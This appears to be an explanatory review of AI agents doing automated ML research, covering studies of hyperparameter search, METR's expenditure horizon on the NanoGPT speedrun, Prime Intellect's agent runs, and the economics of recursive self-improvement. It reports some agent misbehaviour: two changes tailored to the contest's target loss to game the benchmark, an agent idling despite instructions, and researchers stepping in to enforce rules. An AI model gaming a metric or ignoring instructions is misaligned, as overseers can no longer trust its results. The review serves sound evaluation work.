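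Li analysed 838 experiments and obtained an $\eta^2$ of 0.94. Li concludes from this that architecture accounts for 94 percent of the variation and settings for 6 percent, and that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

The first figure depends on how often the agents tried each combination. When Li took ten experiments from each group, architecture accounted for 50 percent. Most of the effect also came from the backbone. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, the choice of encoder accounted for only 3.5 percent. The most important step was therefore picking a good existing network, which is useful but far from inventing a new one.

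The conclusion about the agents doesn't follow from the variance. If a menu contains one excellent backbone and several poor ones, random sampling will also produce scores that depend mostly on the backbone. In Li's check on a second dataset, architecture accounted for 75 percent of the variation even though all 31 designs were random, with no agent involved. Wijaya's experiment answers the question more directly by comparing an agent that was barred from changing the architecture with one that was free to change it.

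Li also compared the agents with random designs trained from scratch. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.985 and the random designs' best was 0.965. But Li started counting after the last bug fix, when the agents had already run about 7,500 experiments and settled on V-JEPA 2. Li reports the overall best score as 0.9245 in one table and over 0.99 in another, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

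For most of the campaign, bugs made the program silently ignore the agents' choice of loss function and use the wrong split of the data for evaluation. The agents fixed 52 of 64 crashes on the first attempt, but people had to find the bugs that didn't cause a crash. Over the three days of repairs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925.

### Taking the language model out

The language model may contribute little to an agent's good result. Researchers can test this by replacing the model with something simpler and keeping the rest of the system the same.

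Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, did this for eight classification tasks on tables of data, such as predicting which customers will leave. The methods chose among four standard kinds of model, including random forests, and tuned their settings. The language-model advisor used Claude Haiku. The table shows the average best accuracy, in percent, on the data used for choosing between configurations:

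| Configurations tested | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Language-model advisor | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |

The advisor's large apparent lead at the start comes from its first configuration, a fixed default (a random forest with 100 trees) that the program tests before it calls the language model. The model's own proposals then added 0.40 points, but on held-out test data they added nothing (−0.01 points).

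When the researchers gave random search the same default, the advisor led by 0.20 points after two configurations, was level after five, and trailed by 0.37 points after twelve. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, all nine methods started from Karpathy's settings, so none had a better starting point.

In the second test, using a language model changed the designs but not their accuracy. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (Loo and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a search for neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations quickly. The program simulates 16 laboratories over 20 rounds. In each round, a language model (gemma3:12b) acts for every laboratory, planning its next design and reviewing designs from the others. In a second version, simple rules do both jobs, moving each laboratory towards the best designs found so far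 and giving more votes to more accurate designs.

| Problem | Error: model / rules | Parameters: model / rules | Minutes: model / rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise regression | 0.042 / 0.041 | 487,000 / 198,000 | 90 / 26 |
| Advection | 0.016 / 0.018 | 273,000 / 456,000 | 97 / 29 |
| Burgers equation | 0.080 / 0.071 | 472,000 / 197,000 | 108 / 41 |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.0009 / 0.0007 | 2.2 million / 5.6 million | 271 / 103 |
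| Darcy flow | 0.0095 / 0.0096 | 1.4 million / 970,000 | 174 / 100 |

Over three runs of each version, the errors were statistically indistinguishable on all five problems. Loo and Braga-Neto emphasise that the language model found smaller networks, but it did so on only two problems, while the rules found smaller ones on the other three. Even the Navier–Stokes result is uncertain, since one of the three rule-based runs found a network with 921,000 parameters, smaller than any the language model found, with a low error of 0.0006.

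The language model did add variety. It combined several types of layer in every winning design, while the rules often settled on one type, partly because it was instructed to propose something different whenever the laboratories began to agree. However, its runs took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long, and the rules could have tested many more designs in the same time.

### Ten weeks of keep or discard

Autoresearch keeps an edit only if it immediately improves the score. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) studied the effects of this rule over a longer period in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They had an agent, running on a frontier language model that the paper doesn't name, try to improve an unusual image network. Attention in an ordinary vision Transformer compares different parts of the image, but in this network it could compare only channels, the features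 computed across the whole image. The agent made about a hundred changes, one at a time, over ten weeks and roughly 2,400 GPU-hours.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 percent. The first change accounted for 21.41 points, or 79.5 percent of the gain. It added a feedforward layer to each attention block, as standard Transformers have had since 2017, and the agent could make the change by editing a setting. The size of this gain therefore owes as much to the weak starting point as to the agent. The network also grew from 1.7 to almost 6 million parameters during the first phase, which probably helped.

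Progress then slowed. Nine of the first 13 changes were improvements, but only 6 of the next 29 were, and those 6 added an average of 0.17 points each. The researchers then gave the agent access to papers, allowed it to make more changes to the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5 to 76 percent, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. Because the researchers did all of this at once, nobody can tell whether the papers or the new instructions caused these increases.

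Keeping only immediate improvements turns the search into greedy hill-climbing. If two changes help only together, the agent tests the first, sees no gain and discards it before trying the second. It also can't return to an earlier design that might have led further. The rule also doesn't account for noise. The agent kept one change for a gain of 0.01 points, which is one image in 10,000.

The last phase, on ImageNet, shows the problem. The agent made 18 changes and kept two, raising accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent with a fifth more parameters. After the second success, it tried five variations on the same idea, and all failed. In its notes from this period, the agent called for a switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but it usually proposed another variation next.

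Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this behaviour to the rule and a smaller part to the model, which made more cautious proposals after bold ones failed. That is reasonable, but their evidence is one run of one agent, and they didn't try a different rule. The 16-agent team described earlier also built on its own best designs, and its winning design came from a chain of four agents' ideas.

Testing several changes at once is another way to make the search less greedy. With 16 GPUs, an autoresearch agent could try about a dozen edits in each five-minute round and compare them before choosing. A commenter on Hacker News calculated that this agent used twice as many GPU-hours as an agent with a single GPU, since it reached the same result in an eighth of the time.

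Someone also supervised the ten-week run for one to two hours a day while it was active. If that covered 50 working days, the wages would come to 5,000 to 10,000 dollars at 100 dollars an hour, compared with 4,800 dollars for the GPUs at 2 dollars an hour.

### When prior knowledge saves experiments

An agent's prior knowledge, like a human researcher's, raises the average quality of its proposals but tends to make them more alike. After $N$ experiments, random search's best design is expected to be $E(N)$ standard deviations better than the average random design. If the agent's proposals are on average one standard deviation better than random ones but half as varied, its best design is expected to be $1 + 0.5\,E(N)$ standard deviations better than the average random design. The agent is therefore ahead until $E(N)$ reaches 2, at about 27 experiments, after which random search is ahead.

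These figures are invented, and a good agent would also learn from its results. But the tabular study followed this pattern, with the advisor slightly ahead after two configurations and behind after twelve. Much of the shortfall came from one task, recognising types of vehicle from their outlines. The default configuration scored 73.5 percent there, and random search found one that scored 82.4. The advisor with Claude Haiku stayed at 73.3 even after 40 attempts, because it kept proposing sensible configurations close to the default.

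Stronger models can avoid this problem. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test with seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0 percent on the vehicle task, while GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 73 and 75 percent. Across all eight tasks, the two best advisors averaged 89.9 percent after 12 proposals. TPE with the same default would have averaged about 89.7 percent, judging by its lead over the original advisor. The paper's conclusion that an advisor adds nothing therefore holds for the weaker models but not clearly for these two.

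An agent's knowledge is most useful when it suggests changes outside the predefined settings. In a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent did a lot of tuning but also added new connections between layers, some of which helped, and the training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. TPE could not have added those connections, because no setting in the script corresponded to them. However, people had already worked them out, and Karpathy told the agent where to look.

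Knowledge can also be wrong for the problem at hand. In ordinary Transformers, splitting attention into several parallel "heads" usually helps. The agent in the ten-week study tried this twice on its unusual network, lost 1.13 and 0.36 points, and went back to one head. It was slower to recheck its own earlier findings. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, had hurt results on CIFAR-10, so the agent initially left it off for CIFAR-100, where turning it on gained 0.77 points.

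None of the tests against classical algorithms included GPT-6 Astra, the newer model behind the 16-agent team. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, replacing Qwen3.5-27B with Claude Opus 4.6 was enough for the code-editing agent to match TPE, so a newer model might well outperform it. The length of each experiment also matters. TPE did well with nearly 300 runs of five minutes each, whereas the 16-agent team tested only 63 candidates, at about 14 GPU-hours each. With so few experiments, a search benefits more from good first guesses, and a lack of variety hurts it less.

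## How do agents compare with human researchers for the same money and time?

A fair comparison needs a task that people have worked on for a long time, with a record of their progress and some idea of its cost. The best public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in May 2024 and from which Karpathy's agent later took some of its ideas. Contestants submit faster versions of a shared script that trains a small language model. Once the maintainer confirms that a submission is faster, it becomes the version to beat.

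| Track | Starting model | Target loss | Measure | What contestants can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million parameters | 3.28 | Training time on eight H100 GPUs | Architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters and low-level code |
| Medium | 350 million parameters | 2.92 | Training time on eight H100 GPUs | The same |
| Optimiser (Track 3) | 124 million parameters | 3.28 | Number of training steps | Optimiser, schedules, starting weights and related hyperparameters |

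A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. The small and medium tracks allow architecture search. The optimiser track keeps the network and data fixed and sets no limit on the time per step.

The speedrun has also become a common test for new AI models. OpenAI used it to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used a low-budget version to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

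### Who found the improvements?

In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to help classify the 77 records set by then on the small track. In under two years, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and inventions for 1.6, which multiply to roughly the total speedup.

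METR also rated how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together sped up training by a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas by a further factor of about 1.5. One of the shallower ideas was switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library routine, which made training 30 percent faster. Muon, an optimiser invented for the third record, was among the deepest. Developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Inventions became more common as contestants ran out of techniques to borrow. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of later records were inventions, including a new form of attention in record 58.

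Four of the records are credited to an AI agent and a person together. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records would get the same rating. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. These records don't show whether agents are cheaper, because the teams did not disclose how much computing they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

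### What does a 1 percent speedup cost a person?

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. If $a(x)$ is the agent's speedup after spending $x$ dollars and $h(x)$ is the human's, the horizon is the budget $X$ at which

$$a(X) = h(X)$$

$X$ is the budget above which a human researcher becomes a better buy than the agent. This definition assumes that the agent starts ahead but stops finding improvements sooner.

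For the human curve, METR estimated that a 1 percent speedup costs about 2,500 dollars of labour. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8 percent faster. That works out to 14.5 hours per 1 percent. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1 percent for records since January 2025, or 2,400 dollars at 150 dollars an hour, which METR rounded up to 2,500.

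The price of an improvement depends heavily on the kind of idea behind it. Before record 19, when contestants mostly imported known techniques, a 1 percent improvement cost about 200 dollars, not counting the work of the researchers who had invented those techniques.

METR treats the human curve as a straight line, although research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. A 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones describes this as

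$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is efficiency, the left-hand side is its growth rate, $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ sets how quickly progress gets harder. As the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, efficiency doubled while the hours needed for each 1 percent stayed about the same. That implies $2^\beta \approx 1$, so $\beta$ is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

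The 2,500-dollar figure could easily be too low. One of the two contributors reported spending about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. Including this time would roughly double the price.

### What did 10,000 dollars of agent work achieve?

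METR ran six agents, each with a different language model, starting from record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 on GPU time and language-model fees over five days. The agents' own scores overstated their progress because of seed noise, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

The reruns confirmed none of the progress made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so both have horizons of zero. The other four models have horizons between 600 and 3,300 dollars. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a confirmed speedup of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. At the estimated human rate, 10,000 dollars would buy a 4 percent speedup.

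People also compare well on time. A 1.5 percent speedup takes a person about 24 hours of work, or three working days, while the agents could run day and night for five days.

Experiments took 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, while the main cost for the human contributors was labour. The two contributors each spent only 3,000 to 4,000 dollars on computing for all their records, 25 between them, or roughly 240 to 320 dollars per record, compared with 3,600 dollars of labour. They often worked on a single GPU and used eight only for final tests. A 10,000-dollar agent run could therefore use about twice as much computing as either contributor had used in total.

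The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For one record, a contributor spent about 20 of 25 hours looking for a promising idea. For another, a contributor tried around 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and one worked.

METR thinks its agents used their GPUs wastefully and that a better set-up would cut the cost. But cheaper experiments would not raise an agent's horizon much if it stops finding improvements at 1.5 percent. The price of human work matters more, as METR's sensitivity test shows. The speedups in brackets are the horizon divided by the human price:

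| Human price of 1 percent | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 120 dollars (0.12%) | 160 dollars (0.16%) |
| 2,500 dollars | 3,300 dollars (1.3%) | 2,300 dollars (0.9%) |
| 10,000 dollars | 14,400 dollars (1.4%) | 9,400 dollars (0.9%) |

The speedup at the horizon is nearly the same at the two higher prices, because the agents have almost stopped improving by then. The agents lose their lead almost immediately at the lowest price, and the ranking of the two models reverses. The 14,400 dollars exceeds the spending limit, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress. If counting the thinking time doubled the human price to 5,000 dollars, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be around 7,000.

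### Would the maintainer accept the agents' changes?

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the maintainer would have accepted seven. The rejected changes included some of the larger gains, so the acceptable ones accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speedups of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 percent, which would cost about 2,250 and 1,250 dollars at the human rate.

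The agents' best changes resembled good human work. GPT-5.5 studied the timing of its training steps and rewrote the data-loading code, for a gain of 0.4 percent. Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave a larger share of it to the final stage, which uses longer texts. That change produced a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 percent.

Two of the rejected changes were tailored too closely to the contest's target loss. One extended training past the planned end and stopped it at the first check where the loss reached the target. The other stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both saved time in this contest but would be of little use for training a different model.

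Much of the rest was tuning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the script, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. Humans who set records more often change the architecture or the underlying software.

### Why do agents lead on small budgets and fall behind on large ones?

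An agent that beats a person on a budget of 1,000 dollars may still lose on a budget of 10,000, even though the larger budget pays for ten runs. METR explains this with an *apple-picking model*, in which an agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

Suppose a script has 100 possible improvements, each worth a 0.1 percent speedup. A person can find any of them for 250 dollars each, while an agent can find only 15 of them, for 50 dollars each. After 750 dollars, the agent has sped up the script by 1.5 percent and the person by 0.3 percent. Spending more on the agent adds nothing, because a second run would find the same 15 improvements. The person catches up after spending 3,750 dollars, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

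The best plan in this example is to spend the first 750 dollars on the agent and then hire the person. That saves 3,000 dollars compared with using the person throughout. METR calls this amount the *cost saving* and considers it a somewhat better measure of the agent's economic value, though one that is harder to estimate.

The model also predicts that earlier work by agents will shorten the horizon, because it uses up the easy improvements, but that earlier human work will not change how agents compare with people. Record 78 already included some changes made by agents, so METR expected its own agents to gain less than they would have on a script improved only by people.

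Starting from an older record would avoid this problem, but the models' training data may then include later improvements. Opus 4.7 applied such improvements from its training data when METR started agents from record 12, which dates from 2024, so METR discarded those runs. None of the models showed signs of having been trained on records after 78.

In an earlier METR benchmark, agents also did better than human experts when time was short and worse when there was more of it. Wijk and colleagues introduced the benchmark, RE-Bench, in 2024 as a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and 24 percent of the attempts matched or beat a strong reference solution. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread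 over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

The apple-picking model fits these results, but the NanoGPT evidence for it comes from one run per model on one problem. The newer models' gains also kept growing as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount with each doubling, so the limit on what they could find was not completely sharp.

The expenditure horizon also covers only agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that people and AI more commonly work together. If agents find the easy improvements and people find the difficult ones, a team should do at least as well as either alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about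 4.4 hours to match what people achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. Because nobody in the comparison worked without AI, it shows only the benefit of using a better assistant.

### Ten thousand runs on the optimiser track

In spring 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect gave two agents far more computing than METR had. Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on the speedrun's optimiser track (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against the human record of 2,990.

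At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the computing would cost 28,000 dollars. The agents beat the human record by 2 percent, an improvement that would cost 5,000 dollars at METR's estimated rate for human researchers. The comparison is rough because that rate comes from the small track, and the agents' budget also paid for catching up with the human record. In the first round, their best independent results were 3,100 steps for Claude and 3,296 for Codex.

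Human contestants supplied many of the ideas. The agents could read other people's submissions, and both agents' final recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon published by another contestant. Claude found it only because the researchers had restarted the program, which made Claude check for new submissions. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

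The researchers also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In the first round, Claude spent a total of about 22 hours waiting for instructions, although it had been told to continue. Codex kept working but could spend hours tuning the same few settings.

The agents sometimes rejected good ideas after unfair tests, such as trying a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate. In the first round they dropped an optimiser called SOAP for this reason, but both final recipes used a version of it. They also tended to keep adding parts without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing unnecessary parts from Claude's final recipe and retuning it saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

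### How close did agents get without the internet?

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and a script that needed 3,290 training steps to reach a target loss. The human record by then was 2,600 steps. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and reach an average loss slightly below the target.

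Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7 percent of the gap:

$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = \frac{564}{690} = 0.817$$

Its run lasted 8.7 days, so it used 8.7 × 24 × 8 ≈ 1,670 GPU-hours. That is about an eighth of the computing used in the spring experiment, for a better result. The table gives the best run of five models, with GPU-hours calculated from the run times in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

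| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Experiments | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 1,670 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 560 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 1,170 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 210 |

Fable 5 made half of its gain in the first 24 hours and needed more than a week for the other half. Still, it kept improving for much longer than METR's agents did. The two best models in METR's test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are well behind Fable 5 here, so METR's horizons probably understate what the newer models can do.

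The computing for the Fable 5 run would cost about 3,300 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour, plus fees for 800 million tokens. The run cut the number of steps by 17 percent. Whether a person could have done this for less depends on the rate assumed for human labour. At 2,500 dollars per 1 percent, the same reduction would cost about 43,000 dollars. At the early speedrun records' rate of 200 dollars per 1 percent, it would cost about 3,400 dollars, nearly the same as the agent's computing. The lower rate may be more accurate, because Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

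The 3,300 dollars also covers only the winning run. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. Two discarded runs of 24 hours each would add 384 GPU-hours, or about 770 dollars.

Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run or because of a bug in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalisation method in this way. The stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping and retested ideas that had failed earlier after changing the recipe. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together, which autoresearch's keep-or-discard rule would have missed.

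Small differences in the ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. The optimiser track keeps the architecture fixed, so the results show how well agents improve a training recipe, not how well they design networks.

### Why did another benchmark find only 9.3 percent?

*NanoGPT-Bench* (2026), by the AI company Intology, gives a much lower figure, with agents recovering only 9.3 percent of the progress people had made on the speedrun in five months. The tests used Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch, with about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs and no internet access. That is around 520 GPU-hours, slightly less than Opus 5 used to close over half of the gap in Prime Intellect's test.

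The two percentages measure different things. Prime Intellect started from a tuned baseline, reported the best run of each model and allowed changes only to the optimiser and related settings, where much of the work is careful tuning. Human progress in the wider speedrun also came from changes to attention mechanisms, data handling and low-level code. Intology's agents used most of their compute on hyperparameters and rarely tried new algorithms. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex but tended not to implement them.

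The choice of model could also explain much of the difference. In Prime Intellect's test, models that produced a valid result closed between 7 and 82 percent of the gap, although the weaker models also had shorter runs. A single percentage for "agents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the starting point and the budget.

Agents have made considerable progress since 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether they could reproduce known improvements. For each of 19 steps in the speedrun's history, an agent received the previous record's code and, in some tests, hints ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Even with hints, the best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup. A year later, Fable 5 found most of the improvement on the optimiser track without hints.

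### Where people still have an advantage

By November 2026, models had improved further relative to human researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that current public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also measure *time horizons*, which are lengths of time, unlike expenditure horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original tests, and that the new tests include much longer tasks.

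These results don't replace the expenditure horizon, because they don't compare people and models on the same budget for computing and labour. But given these results, METR's July figures, which came from older models, may no longer describe the best agents.

The models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

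One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. The speedrun provides such a check within minutes. An architecture for a large language model may not show its value until a much longer and more expensive run has finished, so someone has to choose which designs to run without that evidence.

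## Could automated search speed up AI development as a whole?

If an automated search leads to a language model that reasons better or costs less to run, that model can make better proposals, or more of them, in the next search. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the modern version of this idea, *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system, "given enough compute", designs and develops its own successor without people.

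In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from ordinary feedback to full automation. They ask when progress would become *self-sustaining*, meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same.

### When does one gain pay for the next?

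Suppose a search finds an architecture that reaches a given quality with half the compute. The next search can then test 200 candidates with the compute that 100 needed before. By the best-of-$N$ formula, this raises the best candidate's lead over the average from 2.50 to 2.74 standard deviations, about 10 percent. But the earlier search has used some of the good ideas. If the spread in quality among the remaining designs has shrunk by more than about 9 percent, the new search gains less than the old one did, and the feedback loop slows down.

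A better model can also raise the quality of the proposals. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in one condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much training compute. $R$ is research effort, $C$ is the capability of the models, and each $g$ is a growth rate. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

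They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the first term 1. Research effort has therefore had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. On their figures, a doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those points also double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent per point. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so 4.5 points multiply research effort by only 1.5.

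A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. Suppose extra researchers raise efficiency by 10 percent. The better models then add about 6 percent, that gain leads to another 3.4 percent, and so on, for a total of about 24 percent.

Better data could easily change this conclusion. The tripling in efficiency covers only pretraining, the main first stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all of training improves tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. However, Cunningham and colleagues think that the value they estimate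 at 9 percent has also been rising.

### The compute-bottleneck argument

However quickly an AI system thinks of new designs, it still has to wait for them to train. Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

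$F$ is the effective amount of research, $K$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is labour by people or AI systems, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits the gains from adding more of the other.

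With $\sigma = 0.5$ and equal weights, the formula becomes

$$F = \frac{2KL}{K+L}$$

With one unit of each input, $F = 1$. Ten times as much labour raises output to 20/11, or 1.82. A hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour raises it above 2. The same arithmetic applies to a project in which researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Reducing the thinking time to zero would only halve the project's length.

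The table shows research output when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weights:

| Labour | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 1 | $\sigma$ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The limit of 2 depends on these values. If compute has three quarters of the weight, unlimited labour raises output by only a third. With equal weights and $\sigma = 0.8$, it raises output up to 16 times, which would transform the field even though compute would still be a bottleneck. The limit also rises in proportion to a laboratory's compute.

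To get from research effort to progress, Whitfill and Wu use

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant and $\lambda$ falls below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $F$ has a ceiling, so growth can run away only if $\phi$ is above 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI. When $\sigma$ is above 1, $\phi + \lambda > 1$ is enough, and they think that this could be true.

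### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price halves and firms more than double compute per employee in response, $\sigma$ is above 1. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

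They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The estimates diverge because the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages as models grew. Compute took a growing share of spending in both versions, which suggests that firms were using compute in place of people if it was getting cheaper, but that they couldn't do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

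The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for research compute, which was that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every firm and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one was constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly distorted. The true ratio may also be very different, since another estimate, cited in a later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, is that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu also worked on that paper, which describes their earlier results as inconclusive.

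### Can researchers get round the limit?

Smaller experiments could speed up research. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this multiplies the number of experiments by a fixed amount but does not change the conditions for runaway growth, unless AI systems keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests. Such predictions are difficult for architectures because the ranking of designs can reverse between small and large models.

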